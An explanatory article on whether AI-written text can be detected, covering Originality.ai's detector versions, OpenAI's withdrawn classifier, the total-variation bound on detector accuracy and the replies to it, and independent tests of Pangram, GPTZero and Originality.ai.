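# Originality.ai and the debate over whether AI-written text can be detected

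## Originality.ai, how detectors work, and OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

Originality.ai is a Canadian company that sells an AI detector, software that estimates how likely it is that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, wrote a text. The company initially served publishers and marketers who wanted to know whether a person had written the work they paid for. Competitors include GPTZero, Turnitin, Copyleaks and Pangram.

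People have argued about whether AI-text detectors can work for almost as long as companies have sold them. Originality.ai reports accuracy above 99% for its current models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a detector in January 2023, withdrew it within six months and then told teachers that detectors do not work. The two companies disagree about how often detectors err and how much error a user can accept, and they have often conflated the two questions.

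### The company and its models

Jonathan Gillham, an engineer, ran a group of websites with a team of writers and editors and sold their spare capacity to clients. After writing tools such as Jasper, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model, came out, clients began to ask whether his writers used them and who should benefit from the time saved. In *Our Answer Is We Don't Know* (Rivera, 2026), an interview from September 2024 published two years later, Gillham said his agency had a policy on this but no way of knowing who followed it. Copyscape, the standard plagiarism checker at the time, did not help, so he built his own detection tool and launched it in November 2022, the weekend before ChatGPT came out.

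He describes its users as anyone who does a copy editor's job, whatever their title. The company's home page, *AI Detector*, now also lists fact and grammar checkers, a plug-in for the teaching platform Moodle, and services for schools.

Originality.ai has changed its detector often. The table below follows the release history in Gillham's *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It* (2026), and all the figures are the company's own.

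| Released | Model | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 1.1 (beta) | Detects GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-3; paraphrasing can fool it |
| April 2023 | 1.4 | Better on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and paraphrased text |
| August 2023 | 2.0 Standard | Fewer human texts wrongly flagged |
| February 2024 | 3.0 Turbo | 98.8% accuracy on its hardest test set, up from 90.2%; 2.8% of human texts wrongly flagged |
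| July 2024 | 1.0.0 Lite | 98% accuracy, under 1% of human texts wrongly flagged; tolerates light AI editing |
| May 2025 | Multilingual 2.0.0 | 30 languages; 97.8% accuracy, 2.4% of human texts wrongly flagged |
| September 2025 | 1.0.2 Lite and 3.0.2 Turbo | About 99% accuracy for both; 0.5% (Lite) and 1.5% (Turbo) of human texts wrongly flagged |
| September 2025 | 0.0.5 Academic | 99% accuracy or more, under 1% of human texts wrongly flagged |
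| July 2026 | 4.0 AI Allowance | Users choose how much AI text to allow, from 0% to 40% |
| October 2026 | 5.0 and 5.0 Max | 99% accuracy or more; scores for AI, mixed and original writing |

Originality.ai retired its Lite, Turbo and Academic models in September 2026 and its multilingual and AI Allowance models a month later, so customers can no longer buy any version that outside testers evaluated before that autumn.

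### Three ways to build a detector

The oldest approach is to measure features of the text. A simple detector demonstrated by the hobbyist atomic14 (2026) uses only counts of four-letter sequences. It reduces a passage to its letters, so that "the quick brown fox" gives theq, hequ, equi and so on, and counts how often each sequence occurs. Other detectors count punctuation marks or favourite words, or measure "burstiness", the tendency of words to come in clusters.

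The best-known feature is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is for a language model. The model gives every possible next word a probability. If the words that actually occur had probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the perplexity of the text is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A text in which each word had a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5, and less probable words raise it. Language models tend to pick probable words, so some detectors take low perplexity as a sign of AI. But plain or formulaic human prose also scores low, and a clever prompt can make a model's writing less predictable.

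A "zero-shot" detector uses an existing language model, with no training on labelled examples, to measure how likely that model would have been to produce the text. Perplexity can serve as this measure, so the method overlaps with the feature approach. DetectGPT, which Schulhoff describes in a guide to detection methods, makes many small random edits to the text and checks how its probability changes. A model's own output tends to be near a local peak in probability, where almost any edit makes it less probable. Human text is near such peaks less often, so edits lower its probability less consistently.

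Originality.ai uses a trained classifier. Its developers label millions of texts as AI, human or mixed, and train a language model to predict the label. The company's system combines several such models. Gillham concedes in his guide that this approach costs more to train and run than counting features, and that a classifier can lag behind new language models until its developers retrain it.

The detector's scores also come without reasons. When Rivera asked what the telltale signs were, Gillham replied, "Our answer is we don't know." He compared the detector to a very intelligent person who reads millions of examples of human and AI writing until they can sort new ones by instinct. Two years later, in an interview with Wright (2026) for *How Much Should You Trust AI Detection Tools?*, he still called the technology "a little bit of a black box". Version 5.0 highlights suspect sentences in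 colour, which helps an editor see where the score comes from. But unlike a plagiarism checker, which can show the source of a copied passage, it gives a writer who disputes the score no reasons to rebut.

### Error rates and the threshold

Detectors of every design output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a text counts as AI-written. That threshold determines two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags as AI, and the false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag. The detection rate is one minus the false negative rate.

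Raising the threshold for labeling text as AI-written lowers false positives but raises false negatives. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) treats this tradeoff as a policy choice. Users first decide what rate of false positives they will tolerate, then choose the detector that catches the most AI text within that limit. Originality.ai used to offer a similar choice. It recommended Turbo for customers who would accept no AI text at all, and Lite, which had fewer false positives, for those who allowed grammar tools.

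"Accuracy", the share of all verdicts that are right, hides the trade-off. If a tenth of the texts are AI-written, a program that calls every text human is 90% accurate but detects no AI text. Gillham's guide similarly criticizes accuracy figures given alone, and cites a US regulator's action against a rival that had advertised one. However, the guide's own entry for 5.0 consists of "99%+ accuracy" and a reference to a separate study.

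Customers can understandably misread the score too, because the company's own pages describe it in different ways. According to Gillham's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, a result of 40% AI means a 40% chance that a machine wrote the piece, not that a machine wrote 40% of the sentences. The verdict changes at 50%, so the company does not count a 40% result on a human text as a false positive. But in Gillham's *OpenAI Text Classifier*, a review of the rival tool, the company described its percentages as showing how much of a text AI had generated.

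### OpenAI's classifier

OpenAI released its detector on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. Schools were waiting for such a tool. A man whose school district had blocked ChatGPT told Fortune (2023) that he expected such districts to unblock it eventually, especially once the detection service was in place.

OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes the tool as a trained classifier. OpenAI collected writing it believed to be human, split each piece into a prompt and a response, and had language models from OpenAI and other developers respond to the same prompts. It then trained the classifier on the resulting pairs of human and AI responses. Users saw one of five verdicts instead of a number. Gillham's review gives the cut-offs: AI authorship was "very unlikely" below a probability of 10%, "unlikely" up to 45%, "unclear" up to 90%, "possibly" up to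 98%, and "likely" above that.

On what OpenAI called a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written texts as likely AI-written, along with 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI said the tool was very unreliable on texts below 1,000 characters, worse in languages other than English, and unreliable on computer code. It sometimes confidently mislabelled human writing as AI-written, and tended to be overconfident about texts unlike its training data. No detector could identify who wrote a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, since the correct list is always the same. People could also edit AI text to escape detection. OpenAI could retrain the classifier to counter this, but thought it "unclear whether detection has an advantage in the long-term".

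On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew the tool, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

OpenAI then made a broader claim in a guide for teachers at the start of the school year. Asked whether AI detectors work, the guide answered "In short, no," and added that none of the tools on the market, including OpenAI's own, had "proven to reliably distinguish" AI from human text, as Entrepreneur reported. OpenAI later softened this answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits AI Text Detectors Don’t Really Work* quotes a version that reads "In short, no, not in our experience". The 2026 text, in OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, has only "In short, not in our experience", and OpenAI now declines to comment on the usefulness of other developers' detectors. This wording narrows the claim from all detectors to OpenAI's own research, but further down the same answer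 OpenAI still asserts that these tools "cannot" accurately identify AI-generated content.

OpenAI's evidence is thin. It reports that its experimental detector labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, that there were "indications" of bias against people who had learned English as a second language, and that students can evade detection with small edits, but it gives no rates for any of these. Famous texts are also an odd test because they appear many times in training data, which makes them more predictable to a language model than a student's essay.

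In October 2026 OpenAI returned to text detection, announcing a watermark for ChatGPT text in the EU to comply with EU law. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's word choices. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still called watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI is keeping the watermark detector from the general public because of missed watermarks and false positives. Because this detector looks for OpenAI's own watermark, it does not reverse the company's position on detectors that must judge unmarked text.

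### From sympathy to a wager

Originality.ai first responded on 25 July 2023, in an update to its review, saying it could "absolutely empathize" with OpenAI's team and commending the decision to withdraw the tool. It argued that OpenAI, as the maker of ChatGPT, would face exceptional scrutiny over false positives and so had to be more conservative. In the review itself, the company wrote that OpenAI's tool looked less accurate because it was "more cautious", not because its algorithm was inferior.

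This is partly right. OpenAI counted AI text as detected only when the classifier was very confident, whereas Originality.ai counts any score above 50%, and a higher threshold produces fewer detections. OpenAI also said it set the threshold in its web app to keep false positives low. But a detector that misses three quarters of AI text to avoid false positives should flag fewer than one human text in eleven. Lowering the threshold to catch more AI text would have raised that false positive rate or, at best, left it unchanged.

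The classifier was 26/9, or about 2.9, times as likely to flag an AI text as a human one, so a flag multiplied the odds of AI authorship by 2.9. If AI and human texts were equally common, a flagged text had a 74% chance of being AI-written, but the label was supposed to mean a chance above 98%. This assumes that both of OpenAI's figures refer to the top label, as their pairing suggests. The classifier may have done better in ordinary use if the challenge set was harder than everyday writing, but on the published numbers it separated the two kinds of text badly, and its high threshold for flagging text does not explain that.

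Originality.ai's own comparisons don't support the explanation either. In one, the company ran seven samples from Jasper through both tools. Its own detector caught five, and OpenAI's was completely wrong on two. A larger test used 100 human texts and 100 that were machine-generated or paraphrased, and counted OpenAI's "unclear" verdict as AI. The review then compares a 79% detection rate for Originality.ai with OpenAI's 26%, although the 26% comes from OpenAI's challenge set and a much stricter cut-off.

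By September Originality.ai was no longer sympathetic. OpenAI had gone from admitting that its own detector had failed to telling teachers that AI detectors in general did not work. Originality.ai responded on 6 September with a press release, *OpenAI Says AI Detectors Not Effective* (2023), in which Gillham insisted that detectors "are effective" and that undetectable AI text would do society too much harm for such "simplified statements". That harm is a reason to want detectors to work, but it is not evidence that they do. More usefully, the reply included an accuracy study with a public dataset and a free tool for testing detectors on one's own texts.

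*Originality.AI Challenges OpenAI with AI Detection Efficacy Challenge* (2023) followed two weeks later, on 20 September. Originality.ai proposed to run 10,000 new texts through its detector. The challenger would give a dollar to charity for each correct verdict, and the company would give a dollar for each wrong one. Half the texts would be human-written informational pieces for a general audience, published between about 2015 and 2019. ChatGPT would be prompted to write the other half, one article under each of the same titles. A journalist or another agreed person would oversee the test.

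The terms favour Originality.ai. If the detector did no better than a coin toss, which would prove the challenger entirely right, each side would still pay $5,000. At 95% accuracy, the challenger would pay $9,500 and the company $500. The texts are also about as easy to tell apart as such texts get, because they are unedited ChatGPT output and ordinary web prose, with academic and legal writing expressly excluded. OpenAI's guide was about students, who write academic prose and can edit what ChatGPT gives them. Originality.ai said it was open to other versions of the test, so a challenger could have asked for harder material.

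It is unclear whether anyone took up the offer. The challenge page still invited challengers in November 2026, but it lists no takers or results. GPTZero has since offered a better-designed wager on version 5.0 of its own detector. It offers $1,000 to the first person who finds an unmodified human text of 750 words, from 2020 or earlier, that the detector classifies as AI-written, and $100 for each shorter published example that GPTZero accepts. Challengers risk nothing, and the prizes are for finding false positives, the error that most harms the person accused.

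### What the company means by "work"

Originality.ai's stated position is fairly modest. The company says detectors will never be perfect, and that anyone who needs perfection should not use them. It says they "work" for users who are content with over 95% accuracy and under 5% false positives, and who would otherwise have no idea who wrote the text. Gillham compared detectors to weather forecasts, telling Wright in September 2026 that a forecast of certain rain justifies taking an umbrella, even though it is sometimes wrong.

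The company also holds that detection scores alone should not decide academic discipline, because even a low false positive rate is too high for that. It therefore largely agrees with OpenAI's guide for teachers, which was about such cases. Many universities have reached the same view, and AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes their retreat from detectors. Originality.ai still sells to schools. To give teachers more than a score, it offers a browser extension that students can use to show how they wrote a piece.

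A detector's use matters so much because the share of its flags that are wrong depends on how many of the texts AI wrote. Suppose a detector just meets the company's standard, with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, and checks 1,000 texts. If AI wrote half of them, the detector flags 475 of the 500 AI texts and 25 of the 500 human ones, so 25 of the 500 flagged texts, or 5%, are human. If AI wrote only a tenth, the same detector flags 95 of the 100 AI texts and 45 of the 900 human ones, so 45 of the 140 flagged texts, or 32%, are human.

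The same calculation for two other detectors shows how much the result depends on the false positive rate. The last row uses the company's figures for 1.0.2 Lite as reported, with its 99% accuracy treated as a detection rate.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Human share of flagged texts if half are AI | If a tenth are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 26% | 9% | 26% | 76% |
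| Originality.ai's standard for "working" | 95% | 5% | 5% | 32% |
| Originality.ai 1.0.2 Lite, company figures | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4% |

The error rates in the middle row are acceptable for a publisher who suspects that half of all submissions come from ChatGPT and who responds to a flag by asking for drafts, but not for a teacher with one cheat in a class of thirty. Even for publishers, errors accumulate. At a 5% false positive rate, an honest freelancer who files twenty articles has a 64% chance of at least one flag if the errors are independent. At 0.5%, the chance is about 10%. The errors are probably not independent, since a detector that wrongly flags a writer's style once is likely to do so again, which concentrates the flags on the same few people.

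## The mathematical argument that detection must fail, and the replies

Those calculations took each detector's error rates as given, but a better detector could have lower ones. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), a group based mainly at the University of Maryland, studied how low those rates could go. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, they proved that no detector can work well if human and AI writing are similar enough. They also argued that language models will keep getting closer to human writing, so detection will keep getting harder, but the evidence for this forecast is much weaker than the proof.

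### Deriving the bound

The proof treats human writing and AI writing as two probability distributions over all possible texts. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart they are. It is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

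A detector with a fixed threshold picks out one such set, namely the texts it flags. For that set, the two probabilities are the detection rate and the false positive rate, so their difference cannot exceed TV:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

This limits the detector at each threshold. Researchers measure its performance across all thresholds with AUROC, the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUROC is also the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text above a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

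Write x for the false positive rate and t for TV. The curve can never rise above x + t, or above 1. The area under that limit is the integral of x + t from 0 to 1 − t, plus t for the flat stretch where the limit is 1. This comes to (1 − t)²/2 + t(1 − t) + t, which simplifies to the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
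|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.98 | 0.9998 | 99% |

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be of little use. At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.5, the bound allows an AUROC of up to 0.875, but a detector that keeps false positives to 1% can catch at most 51% of AI text. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that a plagiarism check needs a detection rate above 90% with under 1% false positives, which requires a TV of at least 0.89.

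One technical objection is that computers do not choose words truly at random. According to Sadasivan and colleagues, Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that a model can produce only one output for any given seed (the number that starts a computer's random choices), so TV is already almost 1. But a detector would have to know or guess the seed to exploit this, which is not feasible in practice. For any detector that runs in a realistic amount of time, the bound still holds with a negligible correction.

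### Do better models write more like people?

The theorem applies to any two distributions, including the articles of two newspapers. It does not establish how far apart human and AI writing are now or will be in ten years. On that point, Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models imitate human text more closely. They concede that this is hard to check, because there are too many possible texts to estimate total variation directly from samples, but they offer two small experiments in support.

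In the first, they generated a toy language of three-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) so they could calculate TV exactly. Larger neural networks trained on this language produced output closer to it. In the second, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with the kind of web text it was trained on. To make TV practical to estimate, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group's label and compared the label sequences. The estimated TV was lower for larger models.

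Sorting all words into five groups discards most of what distinguishes one writer from another. It can hide differences but not create them, so, apart from sampling error, these estimates are lower limits on the real TV. The lower limit can fall while the real TV hardly changes. Both experiments also used models trained only to imitate text. Chatbots are trained further to be helpful, which may make their prose less like ordinary human writing. Chakraborty and colleagues pointed out, in the reply discussed below, that a model that writes better than most people also writes differently from them.

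The bound itself offers a better test of the forecast, because it implies that TV is at least any detector's detection rate minus its false positive rate. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives the equivalent rule for a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts: TV is at least twice the accuracy minus one. If Originality.ai's 1.0.2 Lite really caught 99% of AI text and flagged 0.5% of human text, TV was at least 0.985 on the company's test texts. That would be far from zero, though it might partly reflect differences in topic or formatting between the human and AI texts.

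### The paraphrasing experiments

A bad result, by contrast, puts no upper limit on TV, because the detector may be poor. The best-known experiments in the same paper are an example. Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased unwatermarked AI text with software and ran it through the detectors of the time. Their introduction reports that the AUROC of DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector, fell from 96.5% to 25.2%, and that the detection rate of an older OpenAI detector, built on the RoBERTa language model, fell from 100% to 60% at a 1% false positive rate.

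Their detailed results for GPT-2 text are milder. DetectGPT fell to 59.8% and the RoBERTa detector to about 92%, or about 80% when the attacker could check its scores.

On the same paraphrased texts, DetectGPT was close to guessing, while another detector still caught nine in ten. By the bound, the total variation distance between those texts and the human ones was still at least 0.91, so paraphrasing had not made the texts hard to detect.

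The RoBERTa detector had an advantage here, since OpenAI had trained it on GPT-2's output. Paraphrasing cut its detection rate from 96% to 48% on news text from a different model, OPT-1.3B. The detector caught under 1% of GPT-2 text about subjects such as marketing and cybersecurity, even before paraphrasing. Soheil Feizi, who co-wrote the paper, said in a University of Maryland article that paraphrasing can "often outwit a range of detecting techniques". That fairly describes the detectors of 2023, but the theorem is about the best possible detector, which nobody has tested.

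Paraphrasing might also narrow the real gap between AI and human text. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that, under idealised assumptions about how people write, repeated rewriting can bring the distribution of AI text closer to a human one.

### The reply: collect more text

The main reply also came from Maryland. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accept the bound but point out that TV depends on how much text the detector analyzes. Unless the two distributions are identical, TV between collections of independent samples approaches 1 as the collections grow.

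Suppose a feature, such as a particular use of commas, appears in 50% of human sentences and 60% of AI sentences, and the sentences differ in no other way. For one sentence, TV is 0.1. Among 100 independent sentences, a human text has the feature in 50 on average and an AI text in 60, each with a standard deviation of about 5. A detector that flags every text with more than 55 such sentences catches 82.1% of AI texts and wrongly flags 13.6% of human ones. No other rule gives a larger difference between these two rates, so TV is now about 0.69. With 400 sentences, the averages are 200 and 240, four times as far apart, but the standard deviation only doubles to about 10, so TV rises to 0.96.

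| Independent sentences | Words, at 20 per sentence | TV | Best detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.10 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.53 | 18% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.69 | 37% |
| 400 | 8,000 | 0.96 | 96% |

Most of the detection rates in the last column are well below the bound. At a TV of 0.69, the bound allows 70% detection with 1% false positives, but the best detector in this example catches only 37% of AI text. It reaches the bound at only one threshold, where the false positive rate is 13.6%. Chakraborty and colleagues mistakenly treat the AUROC bound as always attainable. For a single sentence in this example, the bound is 0.595, but the best possible AUROC is 0.55. Sadasivan and colleagues show only that for any human distribution, some AI distribution attains the bound. For other pairs of distributions, the best possible AUROC can be lower.

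The amount of text a detector needs grows with 1/TV². If the feature appeared in 50% of human and 51% of AI sentences, the detector would need about 40,000 sentences, a hundred times as many, for the same separation. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the argument to AI text with a human-like component, which shrinks the gap in proportion to its share of the text. If half the text is human-like, the gap halves and the detector needs four times as much text.

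Chakraborty and colleagues also found in experiments that the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. A simple classifier improved from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two texts from the same source instead of one. This last gain is suspiciously large, because if the classifier's scores follow bell curves, a second independent text should raise 0.73 to only about 0.81.

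### Sentences are not independent

Sadasivan and colleagues replied that sentences in a document are often correlated, and that a teacher can hardly ask a student for several essays per assignment. In an extreme version of the example, a text has the feature either in every sentence or in none, and 50% of human texts and 60% of AI texts have it. Sentences after the first then add no information, so TV stays at 0.1 however long the text is. Real writing falls between this case and full independence.

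Chakraborty and colleagues have a version of their theorem for dependent sentences. It groups sentences by topic and measures dependence within a topic by a number ρ, which is 0 for independent sentences and 1 if the earlier sentences fully determine what to expect of the next. Dependence raises the number of sentences required for detection, and the proof works only when dependence is weak compared with TV. For a document on a single topic with a TV of 0.1 per sentence, ρ has to be below about 0.05. Above that, the theorem doesn't guarantee detection, though it may still be possible.

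The reply is therefore strongest for cases like the paper's example of a Twitter account with many posts, and weakest for a single short essay. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a survey partly by the same researchers, that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application. A publisher with twenty articles by one freelancer has much more evidence than a teacher with one essay, provided that the publisher judges the articles together and the freelancer wrote them all in the same way.

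### Which human, and which AI?

In *Who Wrote This?* (September 2026), Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results. Sadasivan's group studied what happens when the distributions move closer together, and Chakraborty's group studied how much evidence a detector can extract from the remaining difference between them. Schnell restates the limit as an error rate. If human and AI texts are equally common, the smallest possible average error is ½(1 − TV), which is 25% at a TV of 0.5 and 1% at a TV of 0.98. The error can be zero only if no text a person might write could also come from a model. More text never makes the best detector worse, but without further assumptions it may not bring the error to zero, as the example of the habit shows.

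Schnell also questions whether there is a single human distribution to measure. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth revision and a scientist writing in a second language all write differently, and AI output varies with the model and the prompt. A general-purpose detector has to handle every combination of human and AI writing, including those that are most alike.

Garland uses this to derive a lower bound on false accusations. Suppose that 10% of students write within a total variation distance of 0.05 of AI output. A detector that catches 80% of AI text must then flag at least 75% of those students' honest work, since the two rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points. The false positive rate across all students is therefore at least 7.5%, even if language models never improve again.

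The numbers are illustrative, and Garland says nobody has measured either quantity directly. The main support for them is a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors flagged 61% of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. But those detectors may have missed differences that a better one would find. As a counterexample, Schnell cites Jiang and colleagues (2024), who built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test. These detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers.

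### What retraining can achieve

Originality.ai has repeatedly retrained its detector as new language models have come out. As Schnell explains, more training data can bring a detector closer to the best possible decision rule, but no algorithm can pass the limit set by the overlap between the distributions of human and AI text. When a detector starts missing text from a new model, it may not yet have learned that model's patterns, or the model may write more like people. If retraining restores the detection rate, the first explanation was right. If retraining repeatedly fails, the second becomes more likely, although a better classifier might still detect the text.

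Once a detector reaches this limit, the company can still trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold, but to reduce both it needs more evidence: longer texts, several texts by the same writer, or a record of the writing process like the one Originality.ai's browser extension keeps. A watermark would raise the total variation (TV) itself, but whoever runs the model has to cooperate.

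Originality.ai does not appear to have replied to the theorem directly. Its 2023 press release, *OpenAI Says AI Detectors Not Effective*, responded to OpenAI's guide for teachers, and the company's *AI Studies* page relies on six third-party tests of accuracy. An accuracy test cannot refute the theorem, but a good result on text from current models would be evidence against the forecast that TV is heading towards zero, at least for the kinds of text tested.

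## Tests of Originality.ai, GPTZero, Turnitin, Copyleaks and Pangram

Measured error rates show how well today's detectors perform and, through the bound, how far apart human and AI writing still are. Recent independent tests cover Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai much more than Copyleaks and Turnitin.

The last column of the table gives the makers' own claims. Pangram's claim comes from a quotation in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), and Copyleaks's from one in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Alshammari and Rao, 2025).

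| Product | Main customers | Method | Verdict | Maker's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | Publishers and marketers | Trained classifier | AI, mixed or original | 99% accuracy or more (October 2026) |
| GPTZero | Schools and teachers | Trained classifier | AI, mixed or human | Over 97% of AI text caught, under 1% of human text flagged (February 2026) |
| Pangram | Journals and conferences, among others | Trained classifier | AI, AI-assisted or human | Under 1% of human text flagged (2025) |
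| Copyleaks | Schools and companies | Proprietary | Percentage AI | 99.12% accuracy (by March 2025) |
| Turnitin | Universities and schools | Trained classifier | Percentage of the text that is AI | Under 1% of human documents flagged, for scores above 20% (2023) |

In *GPTZero* (2026), Adam, Cui and colleagues, most of them company staff, describe the detector as a neural network trained on millions of labelled texts. It sorts documents into human, AI and mixed, and then divides the AI class further. One subclass is "polished" text, which a person wrote and a language model then edited. GPTZero is still often called a perplexity detector, including by the research group Epoch AI in 2026, but that description is out of date.

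### Good rankings, low scores

In September 2025, Jabarian and Imas, who declared no financial interest in any detector, published the most detailed independent comparison. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and at about the same length.

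The ranges below run from the easiest of the four models to detect to the hardest. In the last column, each detector uses the threshold that keeps its false positive rate at about 1%.

| Detector | Human text flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | AI text missed at 0.5 | AI text missed at about 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.05–0.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
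| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.4–14% |

Pangram came first, mainly because it had fewer false positives. At a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero missed less AI text than Pangram for three of the four models, but it also flagged 14 human passages, while Pangram flagged none. When false positives were limited to 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of any model's text. GPTZero could meet that limit only by flagging nothing, apparently because it scored the human passages it got wrong as high as the AI text.

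Originality.ai's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every genre and model, and usually above 0.999, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector missed 37% of the text from Claude Opus 4. Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every human passage scored 0.001 and every AI passage scored 0.1, the AUROC would be 1, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss every AI passage.

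Something similar happened with the novels, which made up half the test. At the best threshold for them, 0.0032, Originality.ai missed only 0.2% of Claude Opus 4's novel passages and flagged 0.25% of the human ones. So the detector could tell the two apart, but it scored much of the AI fiction far below 0.5.

Lowering the threshold only partly helps, because the best value varies by genre, from about 0.35 for Amazon reviews to 0.72 for résumés. Jabarian and Imas found these values by using their knowledge of which texts were AI-written, which a customer does not have. With a single threshold for all genres and about 1% false positives, Originality.ai still missed 14% of Claude Opus 4's text.

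GPTZero objected that the study had read the wrong field of its output, an average over sentences instead of the verdict on the whole document. The study did use that field, according to its appendix. GPTZero then rescored the same texts with its December 2025 model and ranked itself first, reporting that it caught 99.3% of AI text and Pangram caught 98.9%. The difference is 33 texts out of almost 8,000, and GPTZero seems to have compared its newer model with its rivals' original results.

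The rescoring is more informative about Originality.ai because it used the "AI" or "Original" verdict that customers see. Originality.ai missed 18.7% of the AI text, the same as the average of the four miss rates that Jabarian and Imas found at 0.5. Ordinary users would therefore have seen these misses even if its underlying scores ranked the texts well.

### Imitating a particular author

Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on harder material. Its human texts were 495 passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from short, plain prompts and another 297 from prompts that included five samples of an author's work and an instruction to write in the same style.

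| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero (May 2026 model) | Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI text missed, plain prompt | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI text missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| The same, scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, and they made up 10% of the human-written fiction tested. The company had reported a false positive rate of 1.5% for this model. An earlier Turbo model had scored AI-written novels too low, so the company may have made its detector more likely to flag fiction in general, but nobody outside the company can check this.

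Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict on AI text as a miss. Counting it as a detection would cut Pangram's miss rate on imitations to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

By the bound, subtracting Pangram's false positive rate of 0% from its detection rate of 90% on the imitations implies that the total variation distance (TV) on this material was probably around 0.9 or higher. The same subtraction gives 0.75 for scientific writing alone and about 0.5 for Gemini's scientific imitations, of which Pangram missed 16 out of 33. These lower limits are hard to reconcile with the idea that current models have almost closed the gap between AI and human writing, though the gap seems smallest in scientific prose.

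Epoch AI, like Jabarian and Imas, tested Turbo models, which Originality.ai has since retired, so neither set of results can be applied to version 5.0.

### What happens when a new model comes out

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested how well detectors keep working as new models come out, with and without retraining. They took 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them. They then trained their own detectors, set to flag 1% of human abstracts.

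Detectors trained on the same version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. The exceptions were GPT-5, where detection fell to 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, a new model from Meta, where it fell to 3.8%. These two versions also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary.

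Training the detectors on the right version restored detection, so the collapse happened because the detectors were outdated. By the bound, the total variation distance between human abstracts and most versions' rewrites was still about 0.99. These conditions favoured detection, though, because the detectors were trained and tested on the same kind of text and nobody was trying to evade them.

Keeping a detector up to date also takes more than adding new examples. A single detector trained on all 23 versions still missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 separate detectors caught nearly everything but flagged 12% of the human abstracts, because each added its own false positives.

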